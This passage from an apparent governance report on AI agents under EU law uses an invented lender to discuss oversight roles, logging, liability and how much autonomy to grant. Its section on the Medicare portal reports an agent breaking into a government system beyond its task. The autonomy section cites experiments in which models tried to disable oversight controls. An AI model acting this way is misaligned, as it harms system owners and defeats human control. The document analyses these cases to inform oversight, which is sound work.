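The AI Act assigns the duty to prevent harm according to role. Nannini and colleagues explain that when an agent is built on another company's general-purpose model, the Act regulates the model and the system separately. Among other duties, the model's provider must give the system's provider enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. One company can be the model's provider, the system's provider and the deployer at once.

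Article 26 sets out most of the deployer's duties for high-risk systems. From December 2027, it would require the lender, when it uses the agent for credit limits, to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities if it may present a serious risk
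- keep the logs under its control
- tell customers that it uses the system to make or assist decisions about them

The overseer must have authority, which includes being allowed to reject a recommendation. The lender can't meet this requirement just by choosing whichever clerk is free.

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name or trademark on the system, substantially modifies the system and the result is still high-risk, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The lender could easily do the last of these by accident. Suppose it buys an agent that the supplier intends only for handling questions, payment dates and refunds. If the lender's engineers later connect the agent to income data and ask it to recommend credit limits, the lender becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's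 duties.

The original supplier would normally have to help by sharing information and giving reasonable technical access, but not if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. The lender could then be responsible for documenting an agent whose inner workings it has no right to see. The lender's engineers should therefore need approval from whoever handles compliance before adding a tool or a new use, even if the code change is small.

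When a provider uses another company's tools or components in a high-risk system, Article 25 also requires a written agreement on the information and assistance the supplier will give. The article exempts some free and open-source components. The agreement can secure access to records, but the provider can't use it to escape its own legal duties.

### What the logs must contain

Whoever has to explain a payment needs a record of it. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify risky situations and substantial modifications and to monitor the system after its release, and they must let deployers monitor its operation. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

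Except for remote biometric identification, Article 12 doesn't list the fields a log must contain. Nannini and colleagues identify two draft standards on the subject, prEN 18229-1, which also covers transparency and human oversight, and prEN ISO/IEC 24970, which is entirely about logging. Until they are final, a practical test is to give an engineer who did not build the agent one old refund and ask her to reconstruct it. She would need:

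- the customer's message and anything else the agent read, including the account record as it stood at the time
- the versions of the model, its instructions and its list of tools
- every command the agent sent, with the amount and account number, and every reply it received
- the rule that allowed the payment, or the name of the person who approved it and what her screen showed
- any warning, pause or attempt to stop the agent
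- the time of each event and one case number that connects all of them

Recording what the screen showed helps protect the clerk from unfair blame. If the page didn't show that the bank details were new, a log containing only "approved by clerk 4" would make the mistake look like hers. The payment system should also keep its own log, which the agent cannot edit.

Conversations about debts are sensitive, and the GDPR does not allow the lender to keep personal data longer than it needs to. The lender could delete the full text of a conversation after a set period and keep the payment record for longer. But it has to allow for claims when it sets these periods, since a complaint may well arrive after six months.

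### Late disclosure and the Medicare portal

An explanation is also less useful if it comes late. In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an internal model without the usual safeguards of its public models, and asked an agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

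Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses e-mails and text messages that the Australian government released in November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, it e-mailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from the first access, on 18 June in American time, to that e-mail. OpenAI knew about the break-in for at least the last 29 of those days.

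The e-mail went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and they saw it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. By then, at least 34 days had passed since OpenAI documented the vulnerability, and anyone else who found it could have used it in the meantime. The government had not detected the intrusion on its own, and the prime minister's office did not learn of it until nine days after the e-mail.

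OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That is a poor reason not to tell the portal's owner, who was better placed to check and could have begun with only the address and the method. It could justify a delay in telling the public, particularly while the weakness was still open. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI later apologised for both the access and its response. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports.

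OpenAI's agent caused this breach, and OpenAI had the duty to contain it, although Services Australia was responsible for securing the portal. Only OpenAI could explain why the agent was there. The government set up a taskforce to examine, among other things, whether the incident was a crime. At that point, it was still undecided whether anyone would pay or face charges.

In October, three American agencies published ten practices for responding to incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take (Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*, 2026). The practices are voluntary and cover only the training and evaluation of advanced AI. For personal data, the lender already has a stricter duty under the GDPR. It must report a breach to the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach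 is unlikely to put people at risk, and it may supply missing details later. The lender could adopt a similar rule for any system or account its agent enters without permission. A named employee would phone the owner the same day and follow up as the facts become clear.

### Who pays for the damage

A company usually can't escape paying by blaming its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him he could claim the discount within 90 days of buying his ticket. Another page on the website said the airline would not grant it after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

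Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. A tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not expect customers to check one page against another. It ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

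The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind courts in Europe, but its reasoning fits the lender's agent well. If the agent tells a customer that she can skip a payment without a fee, the lender should expect to honour that promise.

The EU's separate rules for defective products, set out in the new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, make manufacturers liable whether or not they were careless. They apply to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, a day earlier than some summaries say, because a correction moved the date (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Software counts as a product even when supplied through the cloud, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's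 control and puts it back on the market also counts as a manufacturer, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). A company that rebuilds an agent and sells it could therefore take on the manufacturer's liability as well as the AI Act's duties.

A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. This would be hard for someone harmed by an agent whose workings she can't see, so the Directive eases the burden of proof through presumptions. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025) lists several. For example, a court may presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court may presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that what it presumes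 is likely.

Courts can also order a defendant to disclose evidence. Under Germany's new Product Liability Act, if the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective, and suppliers outside the lawsuit may have to disclose evidence too, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Claimants have three years to sue from when they learn of the damage, so a manufacturer that deletes its logs after six months may lose the evidence that would have cleared it.

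The Directive partly closes the responsibility gap, since a manufacturer can be liable for a defect it did not foresee. But most countries that have published their plans are keeping a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. Finland is an exception. A manufacturer probably couldn't use this defence just because a particular error surprised it, since everyone in the industry knows that agents make errors.

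For the lender, the Directive's biggest limitation is that it covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data not used for work. Its recitals exclude purely financial loss, breaches of privacy, and discrimination, which are the harms the lender's agent is most likely to cause. A customer whose refund went to a stranger would have to rely on her contract instead. She could claim compensation for a breach of privacy under the GDPR and for discrimination under equality law. The lender can't use the Directive against its supplier either, because only natural persons can claim. Unless its contract with the supplier allocates the cost of the agent's errors, the lender may have to bear all of it.

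Member states also have to write the Directive into national law, and many were late. In Reed Smith's count from late summer 2026, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany published its act on 27 October. Austria had still not put a government bill before parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Until a country passes its new law, claimants there will probably have to use the old one.

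The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped with some claims that the product rules leave out. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, the European Parliament argued about reviving it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialist and Green members wanted AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, said the AI Act already provided a full rulebook.

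The AI Act sets duties and fines but doesn't give victims a right to compensation, so Kokalari's reply leaves the question of payment open. The comparison with other manufacturers is also not quite right, because the product rules already make AI providers liable in the same way for the damage those rules cover, whereas the withdrawn proposal still required victims to show fault. Harm during testing is a clearer gap, because the product rules apply only once a product is on the market or in service. OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal before any release. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wants a new liability act to cover testing and development as well.

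### The lender's responsibility table

The invented lender could assign responsibility for each action like this. It compensates the customer in every case, so the last column shows which department's budget pays for it.

| Action | Who authorises | Who watches | Who can stop it | Who explains | Who compensates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | The head of customer service, who approves the topics | The service team, from a daily sample of transcripts | Anyone on the service team | The complaints manager | The lender, from the customer-service budget |
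| Changing payment dates | The head of credit, who sets the rules; the service team for exceptions | The service team | Anyone on the service team | The complaints manager | The lender, from the credit budget |
| Small refunds | The head of customer service, who sets the limits | One named member of the service team each day | Anyone on the service team | The complaints manager, using the payment log | The lender, from the customer-service budget |
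| Large refunds | The clerk who releases the payment | The payments manager, who also sets the clerks' workload | Any clerk, or anyone on the service team | The clerk for her decision; the payments manager for the process | The lender, from the payments budget |
| Credit limits | The credit officer | The head of credit, who compares decisions across groups | The credit officer in one case; the head of credit in all cases | The credit officer, with information from the provider | The lender, from the credit budget |

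The head of customer service answers for the agent's small refunds, though she will never see most of them. She decided that the agent could pay them without asking, and if it pays too many wrong ones, her department loses money and she has a reason to change the rule. If another department bore the cost, she would gain from the faster service and could ignore the errors.

The lender can easily put a name in every cell of the table without giving those people any power. It can check for this by asking them to carry out the tasks the table assigns them. For example, it could ask whoever is on duty on a Sunday evening to stop the refunds, and time how long it takes for test payments to stop. If that person has to phone a manager for a password, the table is wrong. The lender could also ask the complaints manager to explain an old refund, and might find that only the supplier can open the log.

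Some people have formal authority to reject a payment but are discouraged from using it. If a clerk has to justify every rejection in writing but no approvals, or if her manager measures her by the number of refunds she clears, she has good reasons to approve doubtful payments. The lender should ask when she last rejected one and what happened next. If nobody can remember a rejection, the agent may have been right every time, but the lender can plant errors to test whether she can and does reject them. When someone fails one of these checks, the lender should give her the missing access, time or authority, or replace her name with that of the manager who withheld it.

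## Choosing how much autonomy to allow

The managers responsible for the hypothetical lender's agent must decide how much autonomy to allow for each of its actions. Researchers disagree on how to decide this. Some think nobody should build the most autonomous agents, some think developers should fit autonomy to the task, and others think an agent should gain autonomy by performing well.

### The case against full autonomy

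*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collects claims about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, news reports and research. It sorts them under 14 values, such as privacy, safety and efficiency, and examines how the benefits and risks for each value change as a model controls more of a program. At the lowest level of the paper's scale, a model only produces output. At higher levels, it chooses between paths, picks tools, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the top level, the only one the paper counts as fully autonomous, it writes and runs new code beyond the limits its developers set.

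Mitchell and colleagues oppose full autonomy mainly because safeguards may no longer hold. As long as developers decide which functions an agent has, they can, for example, block all contact with outside parties. An agent that writes its own code might find a way around the block that nobody foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit of full autonomy, and they prefer semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control.

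They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. This is a good argument for human control, but the people in the example had a second source of information, which a clerk who sees only what the agent shows her lacks.

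Mitchell and colleagues classified risks and did not measure failure rates. Their conclusion that risk rises with autonomy follows partly from their scale, which defines each higher level as giving the system more control. Their "fully autonomous" category is also hard to apply. Coding agents write and run new code every day, and whether one qualifies depends on how firmly its developers have confined it.

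*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems must not develop their own objectives without responsible human oversight. Developing objectives is the highest level on the three-level scale the paper uses. At the first level, a system pursues the objectives people give it, and at the second, it adapts to changes around it. The best of the paper's 12 arguments relies on experiments in which leading models tried to disable oversight controls after testers had strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. If a system can change its goal and resist correction, its past good behaviour is little guarantee of how it will behave later. Models' stated reasoning also doesn't always match their real reasoning, which would make such a change harder to detect.

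Some other arguments are weaker. Adewumi and colleagues cite OECD figures, based on international media reports, in which AI incidents stayed below 100 for about seven years, then rose above 600 after February 2023. But by then far more people were using AI and journalists were paying more attention to it, so the figures can't show that autonomy caused the rise. The prospect of job losses may be a reason to keep people employed, but it isn't evidence that their oversight prevents harm.

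One objection to a ban is that people slow progress that would benefit everyone. Adewumi and colleagues reply that removing people would leave them with nothing meaningful to contribute, but this is a value judgement and won't persuade somebody waiting for a new medicine. Another objection is that developers can make AI safe through training, testing and safety frameworks. Adewumi and colleagues welcome these measures but point out that they guarantee nothing. A United Nations panel of 40 experts likewise found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions, and no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* (2026).

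Neither proposal would stop the lender from using its agent. The agent has a fixed list of tools, doesn't write code and doesn't choose its own objectives. Yet no user takes part when it pays small refunds, so it does that task at level 5, the top of Feng and colleagues' scale. A manager who hears that fully autonomous agents are unacceptable should therefore ask what the speaker means by "fully autonomous".

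### Fitting autonomy to the task, or letting an agent earn it

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a deliberate choice that developers make for a given agent and environment. One limit for all agents would be too strict for some tasks and too loose for others. They also consider what people gain from doing the work themselves. Somebody learning a language gets little practice if an agent produces every translation, so a low level of autonomy may be better even if the agent could do everything alone.

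But Feng and colleagues describe the levels without recommending one, and Zheng and colleagues criticise the scale for offering no way to choose a level or reason about the consequences. Leaving the choice to developers is also a problem when they profit from autonomy and others bear the harm.

The idea that autonomy should be earned comes from how organisations treat people. A new clerk may know how to calculate a refund but still need a signature for her first few months. Zheng and colleagues make a similar comparison and want organisations to be able to raise or lower an agent's permitted autonomy in steps. They expect most applications to stay at their levels A1 to A3, where people still do or supervise the work. The best argument for this approach is that performance on the real task is better evidence than a supplier's promise or a general benchmark.

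The comparison with employees has limits, though. An agent is less likely than a careful clerk to ask for help with a strange refund, and its supplier can suddenly replace the model. An agent's clean record may also be partly due to corrections made by people. The lender should therefore increase autonomy only on evidence from the same action and the same version of the agent.

These positions are easier to combine than the papers' titles suggest. Adewumi and colleagues leave developers and others involved to choose a form of oversight for each use. An organisation could accept an upper limit on autonomy, start at a lower level that suits the task, and adjust that level as evidence comes in. The remaining dispute is whether external controls would still work if an agent could write its own code or change its goals. This matters much more for a coding agent with access to live systems than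 for the lender's agent.

The European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers also favour matching the rules to the risk. On 16 November 2026, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors published a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They would let lower-risk applications move faster, but want stronger testing, oversight and safeguards for any deployment that is high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. Any one of these properties is enough, so the lender's small refunds would need these stronger measures even though they match no high-risk use in the AI Act.

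The advisers also want the EU to avoid weakening its existing laws and to develop the capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies that build it. DG Humana's commentary *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) notes that the Commission called a joint statement from the two groups unusual. The statement is non-binding advice, so the lender still has to decide how much testing and oversight is enough.

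### Whether less autonomy is always safer

Mitchell and colleagues write that the more control a user gives up, the more risks arise. But in their detailed analysis, they find that autonomy increases both benefits and risks for some values, including efficiency. They also mention that hunger and mood can make a person inconsistent but not an agent, and that robots can defuse bombs so that people don't have to.

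Less autonomy makes an action safer only if the person who takes over does better than the agent and acts in time. The lender's clerks would not do better if they had to approve all 2,000 refunds, because in the invented trial they caught far fewer errors on busy days. Delay can also do harm. Suppose a fraudster changes a customer's bank details at two in the morning, and the agent notices but needs a clerk's consent to freeze the next payment. If the payment goes out at six and the clerk arrives at eight, the money is lost because the agent had to wait. Freezing a payment is easy to reverse, so the lender can let the agent freeze payments without approval, even if it needs approval to make them.

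Limiting an agent to giving advice also leaves some risk. Zheng and colleagues note that advice can indirectly make human decisions worse. The lender should therefore compare the whole process with and without an approval point.

### When an approval point pays

For routine payments, the lender can make this comparison in money. Let *e* be the agent's error rate, *L* the average loss per error, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *r* the cost of a review. Without approval, the expected loss per action is *e* × *L*. With approval, it is (1 − *c*) × *e* × *L*, plus the cost of the review. Approval therefore saves money if

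*c* × *e* × *L* > *r*

The break-even catch rate is *r* / (*e* × *L*). For the invented lender, the figures might be:

| | Small refunds | Large refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 1% | 2% |
| Loss per error | €100 | €2,500 |
| Expected loss per refund | €1 | €50 |
| Cost of a review | €2 | €10 |
| Break-even catch rate | 200% | 20% |

The loss per error is 25 times as high for large refunds as for small ones, although the refunds are only about ten times as large. The lender recovers part of most wrong small refunds, but a wrong large one may also involve legal costs. The cost of a review includes follow-up calls and the interruption to the clerk's other work.

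Approval can't pay for small refunds. Even a perfect clerk would save €1 per refund on average and cost €2. For large refunds, the result depends on the clerks:

| Catch rate | Loss prevented in 100 large refunds | Cost of reviews | Monthly result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | €4,000 | €1,000 | €3,000 gain |
| 60%, the lender's clerks on quiet days | €3,000 | €1,000 | €2,000 gain |
| 25%, the same clerks on busy days | €1,250 | €1,000 | €250 gain |
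| 13.6%, the testers in Anthropic's experiment | €680 | €1,000 | €320 loss |

The clerks' 60% catch rate on quiet days comes from only 40 planted errors, so the 95% range is about 45% to 74%. That whole range is above the break-even rate of 20%, so the lender can be fairly confident that approval saves money on quiet days. On busy days, the range is about 14% to 40%, which includes the break-even rate, so approval might lose money.

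The calculation also shows where to place approval points. Suppose 40 of the 1,900 small refunds each month go to newly changed bank accounts, and 10% of those are wrong. The break-even catch rate for this group is 20%, the same as for large refunds. At a catch rate of 60%, the clerks would prevent €240 in losses for €80 of work. They would review 140 refunds a month in total, or about seven per working day, still close to the number on quiet days in the test.

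The rule also applies to automated checks. A check that costs five cents per small refund needs to catch only 5% of errors to pay for itself.

If the agent improves, approval becomes harder to justify. At an error rate of 0.5%, the clerks would need to catch 80% of wrong large refunds for approval to break even, and at 0.4% they would need to catch all of them. Their catch rate may well fall too. The lender should repeat the calculation when either rate changes.

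### What the calculation leaves out

Customers have to wait for a clerk. If each wait costs a customer the equivalent of €5, the cost of reviewing a large refund rises to €15 and the break-even catch rate rises to 30%. Clerks also stop some correct refunds, 3% of them in the lender's test. If each of these false alarms costs €50 to sort out, they add about €1.50 per refund.

Rare disasters can greatly change the result. Suppose that, without a daily limit, each small refund carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fault that cost €200,000. The expected loss per refund would rise by €2 to €3, and the break-even catch rate would fall from 200% to 67%. The lender could not practically confirm so small a chance by testing, because it would need about 300,000 refunds without a disaster to show that the chance was no higher. It should limit the number and size of payments so that the disaster cannot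 happen, rather than rely on a clerk to spot it.

The calculation also treats every error as separate. If 19 wrong refunds have the same cause, a clerk who catches the first may prevent the other 18, so approval is worth more than the formula gives. It is worth less if the agent and the clerk rely on the same incorrect record, because she will miss the same errors. For small refunds, the lender could check one payment in 20 afterwards, for about €190 a month. That would probably reveal a fault that affected every payment, but it would not prevent single errors.

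Above all, the formula assumes that money can make up for the harm. This is roughly true if the lender repays a customer quickly and in full, but not if the agent reveals her debts to her employer or treats her worse because of her ethnicity.

### Why credit limits need a fixed requirement

The break-even formula would give the wrong answer for credit limits if the lender counted only its own losses. Suppose 5% of the agent's recommendations are unfairly low, each costs the lender €30 in lost interest, and a credit officer's review costs €15. The break-even catch rate is 15 / (0.05 × 30), or 1,000%, which implies that the lender should dismiss the officer. But a borrower who can't get credit may have to take a far more expensive loan elsewhere. If that costs her €600 and the lender includes it, the break-even rate falls to about 48%, so the review is worthwhile if the officer catches more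 than that share of the unfairly low recommendations.

Including the borrower's loss doesn't solve the problem, because the formula adds up gains and losses across everyone. If most of the unfair recommendations affected one ethnic minority, savings for other customers could still outweigh the harm in the total, without making the discrimination acceptable or legal. The officer may also miss the pattern when she reviews files one at a time, so her measured catch rate for discrimination could be close to zero. Under the formula, that low rate would count in favor of removing her, when the right response is to add a comparison across groups.

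The lender should therefore make it a fixed rule that an officer decides every credit limit and that someone regularly compares the decisions across groups. The AI Act will in any case require human oversight of this use from December 2027.

A fixed requirement still needs testing. If officers make worse decisions with the agent's recommendation than without it, the lender should turn off the recommendation and have officers continue to decide on their own.

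### Who may accept the remaining risk

After adding its controls, the lender has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. On the invented figures, about 17 wrong small refunds and 0.8 wrong large ones would still go out each month, costing about €3,700. The managers should also look at a bad case. A fault that misdirected all 90 small payments allowed each day would cost about €27,000 over three days.

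These figures mean little without a comparison. If clerks working without the agent would make more errors, the agent may reduce total harm even though some risk remains. If a cheap measure would halve the risk, the lender shouldn't accept the risk yet. The lender should also set its limits before seeing the test results, as Article 9 requires of providers of high-risk systems. It should look separately at the people worst affected, because a €100 loss that is trivial to the lender could leave a customer unable to pay her rent.

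A manager can accept a risk to the lender's money if that money is in her budget. She has less right to accept a risk for customers, who had no say in the decision. For refunds, she can reasonably accept that risk if customers also benefit from faster payment, know that an AI agent handles their case, can reach a person, and get their money back in full. A sentence in the terms and conditions isn't enough, since few customers read it and they may have no other way to get a refund. No manager can accept unlawful discrimination on a customer's behalf, however unlikely it seems.

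Someone other than the person who accepts the risk should also check it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models asks providers to assign four separate responsibilities for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists them as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The Code also expects providers to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The lender could divide responsibilities the same way, although the Code doesn't apply to it. The head of customer service would own the risk of small refunds, the risk department would monitor it, internal auditors would check the evidence, and the board would oversee them all.

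Sometimes nobody should accept the risk. The lender should refuse to deploy the agent for an action if any of these is true:

- The law prohibits the use.
- A wrong action could do severe, irreversible harm, and no control outside the agent limits it.
- The harm would fall on other people, and the lender cannot measure how often it happens.
- Safety depends on a reviewer who has failed a planted-error test.
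- Nobody on duty can stop the agent.

Refusal can apply to a single action rather than the whole agent. For example, the lender has already refused to let its agent change credit limits, while allowing it to recommend them. The lender can also lift the refusal once it has redesigned the action.

### The decision table and the lender's final levels

The table below gives the highest level of autonomy the lender should consider for each action. The lender's assessors should grade severity by the harm to the person worst affected, taking into account only the limits that staff can't switch off. An agent has shown that it is reliable if the upper end of the 95% range for its error rate is below a threshold the lender set before the test.

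| Can staff undo the action in time? | Severity of an error | Reliability shown | Reliability not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Low | 5, observer | 4, approver, during a trial |
| Yes | Medium | 4, with approval for exceptions | 4, with approval for every action |
| Yes | High | 4, with approval for every action | 1, operator |
| No | Low | 5, with limits on number and amount | 4, with approval for every action |
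| No | Medium | 4, with approval for every action | 1, operator |
| No | High | 1, operator | Do not deploy |
| Yes or no | The action could violate a fundamental right | 1, as a fixed requirement | Do not deploy |

Levels 2 and 3 aren't in the table because the lender's actions are too short for much collaboration or consultation. These levels would suit a longer job, such as planning corrections for 500 customers after a billing error. Where the table lists approval of every action, the lender should also check whether its clerks can reach the break-even catch rate. If they can't, the lender needs a better control or a lower level, since their failure to catch errors is no reason to give the agent more freedom.

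The small refunds show how to set the limit for reliability. When clerks catch 60% of errors, approval costs more than it saves if the agent's error rate is below about 3.3%, so the lender could have chosen that as its limit. The agent passes for small refunds, because the upper end of the error-rate range from the lender's 300 test cases was 2.9%. It doesn't pass for payments to new accounts, because the assumed error rate there is 10%.

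If the agent also meets the limits for its other actions, the lender's final levels are:

| Action | Final level | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 5, observer | The agent can read only the file of the customer who has logged in |
| Changing payment dates | 4, approver | Staff decide any request that the lender's rules don't cover |
| Small refunds to established accounts | 5, observer | The daily limit, the weekly total per customer and the one-hour hold all work |
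| Small refunds to newly changed accounts | 4, approver | A clerk approves each one |
| Large refunds | 4, approver | A clerk approves each one, and the clerks' catch rate stays well above 20% |
| Credit limits | 1, operator | An officer decides each one, whatever the cost |

Answering questions stays at level 5 only because the agent's access is limited. If the agent could open any customer's file, a single mistake could reveal someone's debts to a stranger. That harm would be severe and irreversible, so the table would allow level 1 at most.

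## Keeping the assessment valid after release

The lender tested one version of its agent with particular staff and customers, and the autonomy levels it chose are justified only while all three stay roughly the same. They can change without any decision by the lender. As Narayanan and Nagaraj point out, the supplier controls the model inside an agent, so an agent may be running on a different model the day after it passes every test.

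### Changes that make an assessment out of date

| Change | What may no longer be true | What the lender should redo |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or edited instructions | The error rates, and whether the agent stays within its scope | All the test cases |
| New tool or access right | The action inventory and the greatest possible effect | The inventory, the search for failures and the legal classification |
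| New group of users or customers | The error rates and the list of people affected | Tests on cases from that group, and the impact assessments |
| Memory that lasts between sessions | That one customer's case cannot influence another's | Tests on long series of cases, and a check of what the agent stores |
| Change in a connected system | That the agent receives the kind of data it was tested on | Tests with the new data |
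| Reviewers who have stopped reading | The catch rate | The planted-error test |

A change in a connected system is easy to overlook because the agent stays the same. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the regulation think tank CERRE, gives the example of a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. An update that makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients could make the ward alarms less reliable, although nobody has changed the alarm system. The lender would have the same problem if a credit agency changed how it calculates its scores.

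Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a register that automatically withdraws an agent's approval when the model version changes, when another agent it depends on fails a test, or when its reasoning moves too far from a reference sample. An agent without approval cannot run. In their simulation of 17 agents, one agent's failure blocked the six that depended on it and left the other ten running. But the register tracks only declared dependencies, and a real company probably has some that nobody has written down.

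### What counts as a substantial modification

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system also needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

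CERRE describes a retailer that buys an AI system to rank job applicants. If the retailer starts using it to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds video analysis, this is likely to be a substantial modification. Other changes are less clear:

- The retailer retrains the system on the past year's applications, and its performance shifts slightly between demographic groups.
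- Staff lower the cut-off for the shortlist, using a setting that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying model, which significantly changes the system's accuracy.

The answer depends partly on what the provider planned. A provider could state in its initial assessment that it will replace the model from time to time, and specify the tests each new model must pass. CERRE notes that providers therefore have a strategic choice about how broadly to define that assessment. If a provider writes only that "the model may change", that shouldn't count for much, since nobody can have assessed the risks of an unspecified model.

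CERRE also warns that a low threshold for a change of purpose could turn many ordinary users of general-purpose AI into providers of high-risk systems. Apple and Microsoft are among the companies that supported or contributed to the series, and they have an interest in where the threshold is set, but borderline cases do exist. *Article 96* of the amended text requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. In June 2026, CERRE still described them as forthcoming.

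### When behaviour shifts without an update

The definition works best for changes that happen on a specific date, such as a switch to a new model. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an agent's behaviour can change after release. An agent that chooses between documented tools or adapts within a conversation has not been substantially modified if the provider tested for this. An agent that keeps training on new data may have been substantially modified if the provider did not plan for that. The hardest case is emergent drift, in which an agent finds new ways to combine its tools or accumulates memories that gradually change what it does.

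The Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to product rules, doesn't settle whether drift counts as a substantial modification. It treats a software update as one if the update changes the product's functions or performance in a way the manufacturer did not anticipate, the risk has increased or changed in nature, and somebody supplies the modified product or puts it into service. With drift, there is no single update to examine, and nobody supplies the product again.

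Responsibility is also unclear. CERRE imagines a general-purpose office agent that starts, on its own, to do work that counts as high-risk. The Act makes whoever changes a system's purpose its new provider, but in this case nobody chose the new purpose.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that providers cannot currently place a high-risk agent with untraceable drift on the EU market. A provider that can't detect drift can't show that the agent still behaves as it did when assessed, so it can't demonstrate adequate oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging or monitoring. Article 15 supports this argument because it requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.

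The word "currently" is wrong, though. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues called the requirements "already binding", but the requirements don't apply to uses like the lender's until December 2027. Before then, a provider can release such an agent without meeting them.

The conclusion is convincing as a prediction for December 2027, but it is narrow because it covers only drift that nobody can trace. Nannini and colleagues themselves suggest how to trace drift. The provider regularly saves the agent's list of tools, memory and rules, compares its behaviour with the results of the original assessment, and sets thresholds that trigger a new assessment. They also cite a study which found that drift in teams of agents could be measured, although it did not progress steadily. A provider could still miss a rare new behaviour, but the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and an acceptable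 residual risk, so one missed behaviour would not necessarily put the agent in breach.

The invented lender can avoid much of the problem by fixing the model version in its contract and stopping the agent from carrying memories from one customer to the next. Its customers may still change how they write to the agent. That is arguably not a change to the AI system, and so not a substantial modification, but Article 9 would still require the provider to deal with any new risk.

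### Monitoring and reporting duties

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as the system is in use. Much of this data has to come from deployers. For example, the lender's supplier can't see which borrowers successfully appealed against their credit limit, so the contract should specify what the lender reports and how often. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

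The provider must include a monitoring plan in its technical documentation. Under the 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the Commission must issue guidance and a template for this plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the duty starts for the lender's use. The lender's own fundamental-rights assessment will also have a template. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that a draft is open for comment until 15 January 2027 and that deployers will have to use the final version.

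Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents. An incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

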